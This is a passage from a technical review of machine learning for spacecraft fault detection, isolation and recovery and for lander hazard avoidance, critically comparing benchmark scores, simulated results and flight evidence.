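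Goetze and colleagues also changed the scoring. They merged events less than 60 seconds apart and allowed some credit for early detection. Their description of the score omits the true-negative correction, which would probably change little because there were so few false alarms. The credit for early detection could matter more, because pruned Telemanom's alarms often came early.

In September 2026, Alcarria and colleagues reported scores of 0.700 on Mission 1 and 0.698 on Mission 2, using all channels and no labels. These look like a large improvement on 0.061 and 0.241. Their detector also needs only a month of data before it starts, whereas the 2024 baselines trained on half a mission.

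There are several reasons to be cautious about Alcarria and colleagues' scores. They tested on nearly all of each mission, which in Mission 1 includes a dense early cluster of events, mostly of one class. Their running score was above 0.9 during that period and lower afterwards. They merged alarms less than six hours apart, which suits operators but also lowers the false-alarm count. They chose an autoencoder for Mission 1 and a clustering method for Mission 2 after analysing both missions in full. They say they used this analysis only to justify the type of model, not to tune it, but engineers on a new mission would have to choose without the full mission's data. They also state that their scores are not directly comparable with the benchmark's.

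It is also unclear whether the published precision already includes the true-negative correction. If it doesn't, the scores should be about 0.689 and 0.586. On Mission 2 the detector's true-negative rate was 0.801, so it was in alarm for about a fifth of the nominal time, or nearly five hours a day.

The comparison that Nguyen and colleagues published in July 2026 has more serious problems. Its best result on all of Mission 1's channels is 0.781, for a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each related channel. The unsupervised methods scored below 0.1 on the same data. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that supervised models perform better overall, but they do not seem to have scored the two groups in the same way.

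The paper defines accuracy as correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false alarms and missed events, but its accuracy figures for supervised methods do not fit this formula. For the graph attention network on Mission 1's six channels, it reports a precision of 0.8435 and a recall of 0.0115. These should give an accuracy of about 0.011, but the reported value is 0.898. The other supervised accuracies are also too high, while those of the unsupervised methods roughly fit the formula. This is probably because the supervised figures count individual windows, including the many normal windows that a model correctly ignored. If the precision and recall also count windows, they cannot be compared with event-based results.

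The paper also reports identical results, to four decimal places, for a supervised graph convolutional network on all of Mission 1's channels and on Mission 2's 11 channels, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake. It lists an F0.5 score of 0.219 for the outlier method ECOD on those 11 channels, but the printed precision and recall give about 0.48. The stated precision formula lacks the true-negative correction, so none of the paper's scores can be compared with those of ESA-ADB.

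The safest comparisons are among the 2024 baselines on the same channel set, and among competition entries on the private leaderboard. Later papers suggest that detectors have improved, especially on full channel sets, but they don't show by how much.

### Other public datasets

A second ESA dataset comes from OPS-SAT, a CubeSat that the agency operated until May 2024. Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues (2024), in *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry*, released its telemetry with expert labels for training and testing supervised detectors, because they knew of no public dataset of real satellite telemetry with suitable labels. Developers can now test on a different kind of spacecraft, but one more satellite covers little of the variety among missions.

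Before these releases, most researchers used the NASA data that Hundman and colleagues published with Telemanom. More than 200 documents mention it, according to Kotowski and colleagues. It has about 700,000 readings, less than a thousandth of ESA-ADB's total. It consists of 82 separate single-channel recordings with no common timeline, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a detector can find inconsistencies between two channels. They have often mistaken it for a dataset with many channels recorded at the same time.

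Anomalies also make up about 9% of the NASA readings, compared with just over 1% for all labelled events in ESA-ADB. This higher share makes precision look better than it would be in service. If a detector flags 90% of anomalous readings and 1% of normal ones, about 90% of its flags are correct when 9% of readings are anomalous, but only about 8% are correct when 0.1% of readings are anomalous.

Kotowski and colleagues designed their benchmark, ESA-ADB, to address four flaws that Wu and Keogh had identified in popular anomaly-detection datasets. The anomalies may be unrealistically common or so obvious that a trivial rule finds them, and the labels may be wrong. Anomalies may also cluster at the end of recordings, so that a detector does well just by flagging the last part. ESA-ADB avoids the last flaw and reduces the others, but does not remove them all, as the 11 easy channels of Mission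 2 show.

### From a score to a safety case

Even a perfect benchmark score would fall far short of showing that a detector can safely trigger recoveries, partly because real faults are scarce. Lutz and Mikulski's study of seven spacecraft over more than a decade, which Goetze and colleagues cite, found fewer than 200 critical anomalies.

With so few cases, even good results are imprecise. Pruned Telemanom detected 25 of 29 anomalies. If those 29 were independent samples of the faults the satellite will have in future, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would be about 68% to 96%. If a detector found all nine of Mission 2's test anomalies, engineers could conclude only that its detection rate was probably above 72%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of faults, they would need to test it on about 300 faults without a miss. Both ESA-ADB missions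 together have fewer than 150 anomalies, and many of them are repeats of the same kind of event, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent faults would.

Developers can estimate how often a detector will raise false alarms much better than how often it will miss faults, because they have years of healthy telemetry to test on. The false-alarm estimate holds as long as the spacecraft keeps behaving as it did before.

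The labels are also uncertain. ESA's anomaly reports are written for people and usually give only approximate times and a few of the affected channels. Engineers often do not report familiar anomalies. The labelling team had to recheck the complete signals, partly using detection algorithms, and found events that the engineers had missed. This improved the labels but may have favoured the kinds of event that algorithms can find. Kotowski and colleagues accept that some mistakes remain and that nobody can say exactly when many long anomalies ended.

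In four classes of Mission 1 events, the label also depends on whether the ground sent a command, so similar changes in the same channel are sometimes labelled anomalies and sometimes rare nominal events.

As parts wear out and operators adopt new routines, a spacecraft's telemetry drifts away from the data the model was trained on. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. In the last 18 months of Mission 1's stretched timeline, three groups of channels drift severely. Changes in how often the satellite records a channel can also cause false alarms. On three days in the training data, many algorithms flagged small gaps caused by such changes, although nothing was wrong with the satellite.

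Regular retraining helps with drift but makes assurance harder. Alcarria and colleagues trained a new model for each of 161 monthly windows on Mission 1. Test results for one month's model do not automatically apply to the next, so engineers would have to check every new model before it took over, or show that the retraining procedure always produces an acceptable one.

The hardest case is a previously unseen fault on a newly launched spacecraft. Results from one mission are a poor guide to another. The windowed isolation forest scored almost zero on Mission 1's small channel set and 0.949 on Mission 2's. None of the ESA-ADB results above comes from a model trained on one mission and tested on the other. The competition entry is the most mission-specific, because it looks for patterns from Mission 1's past anomalies.

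Developers could test detectors on unfamiliar faults more directly by removing every example of one event class in ESA's dataset from the training data and checking whether the detector still finds events of that class. They would also need to report results for each fault, because the F0.5 score gives a brief disturbance the same weight as a failure that could end the mission. A requirement for on-board fault handling typically concerns a particular failure and how quickly the spacecraft must respond to it, so a detector could score 0.95 and still miss the fault that the requirement covers.

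## Can a learned model find the failed part and choose the recovery?

After a correct alarm, the next steps are to find the failed part and choose a recovery. Learned models can do a fair amount of both in simulation, but there is very little evidence from real faults. The best-documented design leaves the recovery to commands that engineers wrote before launch.

Isolation, the step between detection and recovery, determines how much of the spacecraft has to stop working. The software on Eu:CROPIS, a German research satellite, can restart a subsystem, switch to a redundant one or enter safe mode, according to *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018). A restart or a switch helps only if the software picks the right unit. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) describes safe mode as the usual response when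 a fault is detected late and has no clear origin.

Operators on the ground do most of the fault isolation, then send up a recovery procedure at the next contact, according to *Toward Comprehensive AI-Based Onboard FDIR* (Manca, Campagna and colleagues, 2023). ESA's *Machine Learning-based on board autonomy, failure prognostics and detection* says that conventional methods detect single failures well but are limited at isolating them, especially when several faults combine. Under the ESA contract of that name, Airbus worked on deep learning for detection, isolation and failure prediction. The work raised the technology from level 3 to level 5 on the nine-level scale that space agencies use for technical maturity, one level short of the target.

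### Reading the fault from inside the detector

An autoencoder's anomaly score is a single number, so it doesn't show which part has failed. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, tried to recover that information from the autoencoder's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Their method turns the activations into probabilities for labels such as "offset" or "wheel 2", and they call the result a peephole.

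The method starts by compressing the activations that enter one layer. This layer multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights and adds constants. A standard matrix technique, singular value decomposition, finds the input directions that affect the layer's output most. Capelli and colleagues keep the 50 strongest, the columns of a matrix Q, and compute

v = Qᵀ(x, 1)

where the extra 1 accounts for the constants.

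They then sort these 50-number summaries into 50 overlapping clusters. For a new window of telemetry, the software calculates d(j), the probability that the window belongs to cluster j.

To give the clusters meaning, they run windows with known labels through the network and count how often each label turns up in each cluster. U(i, j) is the share of windows in cluster j that have label i. The peephole value for label i is

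p(i) = Σ U(i, j) × d(j)

with the sum over all clusters. Suppose a window has a 70% chance of belonging to cluster A and a 30% chance of belonging to cluster B. If 80% of the labelled windows in A had a fault on wheel 2, and 20% of those in B did, the peephole gives wheel 2 a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. None of this needs a second neural network, so it adds little computation.

Capelli and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about 850,000 normal windows from an ESA Earth-observation mission. The satellite has four reaction wheels with four channels each, and a window holds 16 readings of all 16 channels. They created faults by corrupting normal windows with noise, a constant offset, a spike, a step or a mathematical rotation that changes the signal's frequency content.

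The area under the curve was between 0.97 and 1. This is the probability that the detector scores an anomalous window higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But Capelli and colleagues used large faults, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, which ordinarily means the disturbance has as much energy as the signal. A wheel that wears out gradually would produce a far smaller change at first.

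The area under the curve also measures only detection, and isolation went less well. When a disturbance affected all 16 channels, the peepholes mostly identified its type, although they partly confused the rotation with noise and steps. When it affected one wheel, they also confused offsets with steps. They located spikes and noise well on all four wheels, but had a strong bias toward placing other faults on the first wheel, RW0, wherever the fault really was.

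A wrong label matters a great deal if software acts on it. Suppose the satellite needs three wheels for full control, and an offset appears on its fourth wheel. The software switches off RW0, which is healthy, and leaves the faulty wheel running, so the satellite has two good wheels in use instead of three.

The test data also contained one real anomaly, which experts had identified. The peepholes matched it to an offset or a step, which was consistent with the telemetry. However, the wheel label is unreliable for those two types, and Capelli and colleagues do not report whether it was correct for this anomaly.

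They attribute the bias to the autoencoder. The bias could also come from the compression or the clustering, since the autoencoder detected faults on single wheels almost perfectly. Like softmax classifiers, peepholes have no label for an unfamiliar fault.

### Naming the fault once something has found it

In *Machine Learning Approaches for Data-Driven Self-Diagnosis and Fault Detection in Spacecraft Systems*, Crotti and Colagrossi, a team in Milan, found that identifying the type of fault was easier than detecting one. Their neural networks correctly classified between 88% and 98.5% of simulated signals as healthy or faulty, depending on the sensor, the manoeuvre and the size of the network. When given only faulty signals, classifiers trained to distinguish offset, drift, spikes and erratic noise were between 96% and 100% accurate.

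The second task was easier because it included no healthy signals and no stuck or missing data. Each accuracy figure comes from about 48 test signals, so the true error rate could be as high as 6% even after a perfect score.

Crotti and Colagrossi recommend using a conventional check to raise the alarm and a classifier to identify the fault. They concluded that classifiers were not robust enough to replace threshold checks. Each classifier monitors one sensor or actuator, so the location of the fault is known from the start, as long as the symptom appears in the failed part's own telemetry.

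A learned model doesn't always identify the failed part. The team's drift detector found an actuator fault by monitoring the satellite's estimated rotation rates. But a drifting gyroscope would distort those rates too, and the network's training data included no such case, so the detection didn't rule out a gyroscope fault.

### From a diagnosis to a stored recovery

Astrone KI, the Airbus concept for a drone-like asteroid explorer, is the clearest example of how a learned detector could fit into conventional fault handling. In *Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation* (2024), Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues trained a convolutional network to detect frozen readings in an accelerometer and in an inertial measurement unit, which here measures rotation with gyroscopes. The network slides small filters along a signal to pick out local patterns.

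The network takes the last 180 readings from both sensors, along with their rates of change, and isolates the fault by producing a separate yes-or-no output for each sensor. It needs both signals because a flat gyroscope signal alone need not mean a fault. A healthy gyroscope also gives flat readings when the craft flies straight, while the accelerometer's readings still change with local gravity.

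The spacecraft's ordinary monitoring service treats each of the network's outputs as a telemetry value that should equal zero. If an output indicates a fault 27 times in a row, the service raises an event that starts a stored recovery. The recovery is the same for every kind of frozen reading, so the network doesn't need to identify the kind.

Gallon and colleagues tested the chain on simulated flights in different directions over a flat asteroid surface. They froze one axis or all three, at the last reading or a random value, with and without noise. Each fault lasted 30 to 110 samples. About 99% of the recoveries the network triggered were justified. Reported recall was 95% for the accelerometer and 85% for the gyroscopes.

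These recall figures are generous because Gallon and colleagues counted a fault as missed only if the network never flagged it. They left out faults that the network flagged too late or too intermittently to reach 27 flags in a row, even though no recovery followed. A fault lasting 30 samples can trigger a recovery only if the network catches it within three samples and flags every sample after that. The test flights also came from the same simulator as the training flights and had the same kinds of fault.

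Conventional monitoring runs alongside the network as a fallback for frozen sensors that the network misses, although Gallon and colleagues note in their companion study that the recovery may then have to be more drastic. This fallback let them try a neural network on a critical function without relying on it completely. But the fallback does not veto recoveries that the network starts, so it offers no protection against false alarms. The team therefore tuned the network to favour precision over recall.

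Mansell's Purdue University dissertation, *Deep Learning Fault Protection Applied to Spacecraft Attitude Determination and Control*, describes software that both diagnoses the fault and selects the recovery. One-class support vector machines, which learn a boundary around normal data, flag unusual telemetry. A recurrent network then diagnoses the fault from the pattern of flags over time. Mansell used a simulator to work out which flags each fault would set off and trained the network on those patterns. The software then uses decision theory to select the recovery. Mansell validated the method on data from LightSail 2, a small solar-sail satellite.

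In standard decision theory, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the one that fits the most likely diagnosis. In an invented example, there is a 70% chance that a wheel has failed and a 30% chance that a sensor has. Switching wheels has a loss of 1 if the wheel has failed and 20 if it hasn't. Resetting the sensor first has a loss of 1 if the sensor has failed and 5 if the wheel has, because of the delay. The expected loss is 6.7 for switching wheels and 3.8 for resetting the sensor, so resetting the sensor first is better even though the wheel is more likely to have failed.

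expected cost of switching wheels = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7

expected cost of resetting the sensor = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8

The software should reset the sensor, even though the wheel is more likely to have failed. It should switch wheels only once the probability of a failed wheel passes about 83%. An overconfident network that output 90% instead of 70% would cause an unnecessary wheel switch in three cases out of ten. So for this kind of recovery, a network's probabilities have to be accurate as well as its top choice.

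Manca and colleagues split fault handling between two modules. A learned Sensing Service forecasts telemetry and raises alerts. A Reasoning Service built on expert knowledge then filters out false positives, infers the likely cause and suggests a recovery, which the spacecraft can carry out at once or send to the ground for approval. They ran the system on a hardware accelerator and tested it on real mission data and on a flatsat, a spacecraft's electronics laid out on a bench. Engineers can inspect the reasoning module's knowledge before launch, which is an advantage over a second neural network, but the module can only infer causes that the experts included.

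### Flying with a failed wheel

Stored recoveries usually rely on switching to a spare. If a satellite with three wheels and no spare loses one, ordinary control software has difficulty pointing it in every direction with the remaining two. Reinforcement learning could produce a controller for the damaged spacecraft.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025), El Hariry, Cini and colleagues trained such controllers for ArgoMoon, a small satellite from the Italian company Argotec. They wrote the paper before the satellite's planned 2022 launch. At each half-second step, the controller receives a reward of 1 if the satellite points within a set distance of its target, and loses 1 if the satellite rotates too fast. Otherwise it receives a smaller reward that grows as the satellite turns closer to the target, minus a penalty for torque.

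They ended up with ten networks, one for the healthy satellite and one for each of the nine combinations of failed wheel and axis to be pointed. They ran each controller 10,000 times in simulation, starting far from the target. Pointing the failed wheel's axis to within 0.57 degrees took between 73 and 143 seconds on average. This is the easier case, because the satellite can point an axis without rotating about it.

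Pointing either of the other axes was less accurate, with an error of about 2.9 degrees. The paper lists average times of 987 to 1,511 seconds for these cases, but each run lasted only 800 seconds. The figures are probably counts of half-second steps, which would make the times roughly 8 to 13 minutes.

El Hariry and colleagues also ran tens of tests on ArgoMoon's on-board computer, while another processor simulated the satellite's motion. The controllers still steered toward their targets, and the team credits this to the random delays it added during training. The team acknowledges that it cannot guarantee stability.

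Two assumptions also make the task easier than recovering from a real failure. Every run began with the satellite and its wheels at rest, whereas a wheel that fails in flight may leave the satellite turning. Someone also had to tell the software which wheel had failed so that it could load the right controller. A diagnosis biased toward one wheel, like the one from the peepholes, would sometimes select the wrong controller.

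El-Dalahmeh, Jabbarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Control of Spacecraft Reaction Wheel Attitude Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a satellite with a backup reaction wheel. They disabled one wheel 3,000 seconds into an 8,000-second simulation. A conventional controller with fixed settings began to oscillate, while their learned controller kept the pointing error much lower.

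The comparison is unfair because the conventional controller did nothing to work around the failed wheel, while the learned system set that wheel's contribution to zero, shared the work among the others and brought in the backup. On a real satellite, stored commands would normally switch to the spare wheel, so a learned controller should have to beat that baseline. The learned controller receives only pointing error and rotation rate as inputs, so the redistribution step appears to rely on another source to identify the failed wheel.

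Wheels can also fail partially. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, give a common model for this:

applied torque = (1 − e) × commanded torque + bias

A wheel with e = 0.4 has lost 40% of its effect, so a command for 10 units produces 6 units plus the bias. A controller can either adapt to the satellite's changed response or receive estimates of e and the bias from a separate diagnosis.

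*Perron-Frobenius Contractive Operator Matching for Data-Driven Reachable Fault Identification and Recovery* (2026) takes the second approach. In simulation, its method estimated the loss on each of four wheels for 25 faults outside its training library, with an average combined error of 0.007 on a scale where 1 is total loss. In one example, recovery control cut the final error in the satellite's state by a factor of about 11. Testing on unfamiliar faults gives better evidence of generalisation than testing on familiar ones, but all 25 were constant losses of wheel effectiveness, so the results provide little evidence of how the method would handle a broken sensor or an intermittent fault.

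Lu and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on reinforcement learning in space and found that most of the evidence came from simulation. Their review includes one learned attitude controller that worked in orbit, LeLaR on the InnoCube nanosatellite, but its trials tested pointing manoeuvres, not recovery from a failure. They also warn that many learned controllers work alongside conventional ones, so good results reflect the whole system, not just the learned controller. In one study of a spacecraft that had captured a target, the conventional controller produced most of the response.

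### Language models for anomaly response

Language models could also help combine telemetry with manuals, procedures and reports of earlier faults. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) notes that diagnosing a complex fault can take a team days or even months, and proposes that people and language models share the work.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tried this on ground equipment. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on reports of past faults in the network that communicates with distant spacecraft (*Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems*, 2025). The model runs on JPL's own servers. At one byte per parameter, it would need about 7 GB of memory, more than 400 times the working memory of the CubeSat that Goetze and colleagues targeted. Much stronger models now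 exist, but a small satellite would have to consult them by radio.

*SatMend* (2026), a paper on using language models to repair satellite software, describes an earlier agent by Campanelli and Hiebl that works in a simulated control room. The agent retrieves documents, analyses telemetry and can issue commands, but only after an operator confirms them. The operator could still approve a mistaken command.

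*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) tests whether language models could choose the response to an anomaly themselves. Three models each received ten written anomaly scenarios. The prompt gave a numerical description of the anomaly, the communication delay, the time available and a fixed list of responses. Each model ran each scenario three times at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 180 calls.

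Repeating a scenario adds little evidence about how a model would handle new ones. Even a model that answered all ten scenarios correctly would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that its success rate on similar scenarios was above 74%. The format also removes much of the difficulty, because the model doesn't have to detect or describe the anomaly, and the correct response is always on the list it chooses from.

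### What a false alarm costs

How reliable a detector has to be depends on what happens after an alarm. Capelli and colleagues set their threshold to flag fewer than one in 1,000 normal windows. If the detector flags exactly one in 1,000 and the satellite records one reading a second, a 16-reading window ends every 16 seconds. A day then has 86,400 / 16 = 5,400 windows and about 5.4 false alarms.

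An operator can dismiss five or six alarms a day. If each one triggered safe mode, the satellite would rarely operate normally. Kepler's first safe mode of May 2013, for example, interrupted its observations for about five days.

One remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row before starting a recovery. If errors in different windows are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which means about one unnecessary recovery every 500 years. However, waiting delays the spacecraft's response by an extra 32 seconds, which is too long for a lander.

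But false alarms tend to come in groups. An unfamiliar manoeuvre may last several minutes and disturb every window during that time. Let q be the probability that one false alarm is followed by another, while the overall rate stays at 0.001. New runs of alarms then begin at a rate of 0.001 × (1 − q) per window, and a fraction q² of them reach three alarms. The number of unnecessary recoveries per day is

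5,400 × 0.001 × (1 − q) × q²

| Chance that another false alarm follows (q) | Recoveries if one alarm is enough | Recoveries if three in a row are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent errors) | 5.4 a day | one in about 500 years |
| 0.1 | 4.9 a day | one in about three weeks |
| 0.5 | 2.7 a day | two every three days |

In the table, each run of alarms counts as one recovery. Waiting for three alarms cuts unnecessary recoveries by a factor of a million if errors are independent, but by a factor of four if q is 0.5. Even one unnecessary recovery every three weeks would be too many if each stopped observations for five days, because the satellite would lose about a fifth of its working time.

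Astrone KI's results show that such correlation is a practical problem. Its consecutive windows share 179 of their 180 readings, so 27 outputs in a row provide much less evidence than 27 independent outputs would. Some false alarms lasted longer than 27 samples, which would have been practically impossible if the errors had been independent, even with one output in ten wrong.

Confirming an alarm with a different kind of check is more useful than repeating the same check. Crotti and Colagrossi suggest running a classifier in parallel with a threshold detector for this reason. If each had a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per window and their errors were unrelated, both would raise a false alarm in the same window about once every six months. But the spacecraft would then respond only to faults that both can detect. It would ignore the slow drifts that the threshold detector misses, and catching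 those is a large part of the reason for adding a classifier.

Engineers can also start with a less disruptive response. On Eu:CROPIS, the software enters safe mode over an error in the magnetic control units only if the error recurs and the redundant unit also malfunctions. If a learned detector triggered a similar sequence, most false alarms would lead only to a restart or a switch to a spare.

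### Do explanations make these systems trustworthy?

Capelli and colleagues call explainability a foundational requirement for trustworthy onboard autonomy, and their results partly support this claim. The peepholes revealed a bias toward one wheel that did not show in the near-perfect detection scores. Engineers who learn of such a bias before launch can correct it or stop the software from acting on the wheel label.

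In flight, a peephole is another estimate that can be wrong. A label that names a wheel looks more authoritative than an alarm alone, and an operator in a hurry may act on it. Capelli and colleagues do not measure whether operators or recovery software make better decisions with peepholes. A language model's written reasons raise the same problem, because the model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong choice.

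The decision tree from the Astrone KI project is a stronger example of why explainability is useful. Engineers can read its rules, so they can predict that it will miss frozen signals with noise on top and use other checks to catch them. The tree found fewer faults than the neural network, but Gallon and colleagues consider an interpretable algorithm more likely to be used in flight.

Engineers could test Peepholes similarly by injecting faults of realistic size on each wheel, letting the software act on the label, and counting how often the satellite ends up with more working wheels than if it had entered safe mode.

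## How do learned models find obstacles and a safe place to land?

A lander heading for a boulder may have less than a minute to steer away, so it cannot wait for help as a satellite in safe mode can. Hazard detection means finding slopes, rocks, craters and other obstacles in a landing area from images or range data. Conventional software measures the shape of the ground and compares it with what the lander can tolerate. A learned model labels the ground safe or unsafe using patterns from its training examples.

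### Measuring the ground

NASA's Autonomous Landing Hazard Avoidance Technology (ALHAT) programme, which began in 2005, produced a conventional method that researchers still compare learned methods with. It starts with a lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Software turns the distances into an elevation map, a grid with a height in every cell. Cameras can provide a similar map through stereo vision, which calculates depth from two views of the same ground.

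For each cell, the program calculates how the lander would stand there. It places the footpads on the map, finds the tilt and repeats this for a range of orientations:

slope = arctan(height difference / distance between footpads)

If the footpads are 4 metres apart and one side is 0.5 metres higher, the slope is about 7 degrees. The program rejects the cell if the worst tilt exceeds the lander's limit. Otherwise it checks roughness, meaning how far rocks and bumps rise toward the lander's underside. A gently sloping cell still fails if a 60-centimetre rock would be under the lander's body and the clearance there is only 50 centimetres.

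The system outputs a list of candidate sites, each with a probability of being safe. NASA tested it in flight on Morpheus, a rocket-powered test vehicle, over ground that resembled the Moon's. But Tomita, Skinner and Ho (2021) point out in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Segmentation for Autonomous Safe Planetary Landing* that the method performs worse as sensor noise increases. A few centimetres of error in each height measurement can make smooth ground look rough. They add that the full calculation may be too slow for detailed maps unless engineers simplify it.

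The lander must also be able to reach the site with its remaining fuel and thrust, and here there is an awkward conflict. Iiyama, Tomita and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Landing Site Selection*, simulated a lidar that views an angle of 11.4 degrees and produces a map of 64 by 64 cells:

map width = distance × tan(11.4°)

From 1,000 metres, the map is about 200 metres wide, but each cell is about 3 metres across, which is too coarse to show most boulders. From 100 metres, the cells are 0.3 metres across, but the map is only 20 metres wide, so the lander has fewer sites to choose from.

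### What landers have used so far

NASA's Mars 2020 mission landed the Perseverance rover in February 2021 using terrain-relative navigation. The system matched camera images to a map made from orbit to work out where the spacecraft was, then picked the safest reachable spot on a hazard map that engineers had already prepared. This avoids known hazards but doesn't protect against rocks too small to show up from orbit.

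When China's Chang'e-3 landed on the Moon in 2013, it hovered about 100 metres up while a lidar scanned the ground for hazards, then moved to a clear area. Tomita and colleagues describe it as the only space mission to have demonstrated autonomous hazard detection and avoidance, although later Chang'e landers used similar systems.

Japan's SLIM landed within 100 metres of its target on the Moon in 2024, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #226*. SLIM found its position by matching craters in its images to a map. It reached the right place but ended up on its nose after an engine failure.

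Space Daily's *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025 either crashed* (2026) reports that every such lander crashed or tipped over. Firefly's Blue Ghost landed upright in March 2025 and worked through 346 hours of lunar daylight. *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch* (Dinner, 2026) calls it the first completely successful commercial Moon landing. Firefly reported that the lander made two hazard-avoidance manoeuvres on the way down.

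The next two attempts failed. Athena, from Intuitive Machines, fell on its side near the south pole a few days later. The company blamed noisy altimeter readings, long shadows under a low Sun, and craters that looked different from those in its reference images. In June 2025 the Japanese company ispace lost its lander Resilience because the laser rangefinder was late in providing valid readings and the craft did not slow down enough, so a better rock detector would not have saved it. Athena's trouble with shadows and craters is more relevant because a camera-based network would have had to work in the same lighting.

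Several landings planned for 2026 were delayed. A rocket explosion disrupted plans to fly Blue Origin's Blue Moon Mark 1 that autumn (Lapointe, 2026, *New Glenn Explosion Just Gave NASA a Headache*), and China postponed Chang'e 7 to 2027 (Scientific American, 2026, *China delays ambitious Chang'e 7 moon mission until 2027*). In October, NASA (2026) announced that another commercial lander, Griffin-1, had passed critical ground tests, but it had not yet flown.

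No public evidence shows that a learned model chose the landing site on any of these missions. Evidence from flight supports conventional hazard detection and map-based navigation, while the evidence for learned hazard detection still comes mainly from simulation.

### Labelling the map with a neural network

Learned models usually use semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a category to every pixel of an image or every cell of a map. Tomita and colleagues gave their network a lidar elevation map of 100 by 100 cells, each 1 metre across. The network condenses the map into a smaller grid of features, then expands that grid back to full size and gives the probability that each cell is safe.

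The maps came from a simulated lidar 500 metres above a real patch of Mars that a NASA orbiter had measured. Of the 1,000 maps, 800 were used for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The labels came from running a copy of the ALHAT algorithm on noise-free versions of the maps. The network received only the noisy versions, so it had to learn to predict the output ALHAT would give with a perfect sensor.

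An ordinary network labels every cell, even on unfamiliar terrain, so Tomita and colleagues added an estimate of uncertainty with a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The program runs the same map through the network eight times and randomly disables some of the network's units each time. It averages the eight probabilities for each cell and calculates the entropy:

H = −(p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p))

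Here p is the average probability that the cell is safe. With natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0.20 if p is 0.95 and 0.67 if p is 0.6, close to the maximum of 0.69. The program rules out landing on any cell whose entropy is above a threshold, which Tomita and colleagues set at the average entropy in their validation data.

Each table cell gives the share of ground accepted as safe that was actually hazardous, then the share of safe ground that the method found. The network trained only on the lowest noise level.

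| Lidar noise (standard deviation) | Conventional method | Network alone | Network without uncertain cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 cm | 2.0% / 75% | 34% / 95% | 5.1% / 72% |
| 3 cm | 2.1% / 48% | 37% / 95% | 7.7% / 74% |
| 7 cm | 2.8% / 0.4% | 37% / 93% | 9.1% / 59% |

The network would be dangerous on its own, because about a third of the ground it classified as safe was hazardous. Discarding uncertain cells raised accuracy from 86.9% to 98.4% at the lowest noise level, but the higher figure covers only the 64% of cells that remained.

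With a good sensor, the conventional method was better on both measures. The network had the advantage in heavy noise, where the conventional method rejected almost everything and would have left a lander with nowhere to land.

A lander needs only one good site, so it can use a much stricter threshold. Tomita and colleagues also tried a threshold at the 40th percentile of entropy in the validation data. In the heaviest noise, this left only 2.2% of the accepted ground hazardous, and the network still found 27% of the safe ground. This is the study's best result for the learned method, because it beat the conventional method on both measures under conditions the network had not been trained on.

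However, engineers would have to pick the threshold before launch, without knowing how noisy the sensor would be. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the conventional method, because Tomita and colleagues kept its cutoff at a 50% probability of safety throughout, and a lower cutoff might have found more sites in heavy noise.

The test terrain was also limited, because all the maps came from one region. The team split the maps at random into training and test sets, so neighbouring scans may have put some of the same ground in both. To save memory, the team loaded the terrain at a quarter of its full resolution of 1 metre per pixel, which removed small rocks. The results are therefore better evidence about slopes and large bumps than about boulders that could break a lander's leg.

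They also simulated a lidar with a few dead elements by deleting ten of the 10,000 heights in each map and filling the gaps from neighbouring cells. The share of accepted ground that was hazardous stayed at 5.1%, but the share of safe ground that the network found fell from 72% to 65%.

Engineers can also build caution into training. Tomita and colleagues describe an earlier loss function that Moghe and Zanetti designed to reduce the number of hazardous areas a network labels safe. Discarding uncertain cells happens after training, so engineers can adjust it without changing the network.

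### Choosing a site during the descent

A simple lander looks at the ground once, picks a site and flies there. Iiyama and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller that can change its mind. Every five seconds of a simulated Moon landing, it receives a new safety map, which an autoencoder has compressed into 32 numbers, along with the lander's position, velocity and mass. It then chooses a target and adjusts a conventional guidance formula:

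acceleration = (K₁ / t²) × ZEM − (K₂ / t) × ZEV

ZEM is the distance by which the lander would miss its target if it stopped steering, ZEV is the corresponding error in velocity, and t is the time left. The standard settings are K₁ = 6 and K₂ = 2. The controller can raise or lower each by at most 1 and can also change the timing. This design limits how far the learned part can shift the guidance from its normal behaviour.

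In training, the controller received a reward of 1 for landing on safe ground, a penalty of 1 for landing on a hazard, and a penalty of 10 for hitting the terrain in flight or running out of fuel.

Iiyama and colleagues tested a learned controller on 1,000 landings in which at least 80% of the ground near the initial target was hazardous. It landed on safe ground 94.8% of the time, compared with 89.7% for a conventional lander that chose its site once, at an altitude of 500 metres. When the controller chose sites but the guidance settings stayed fixed, the rate was 93.2%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing the site repeatedly. The remaining 1.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

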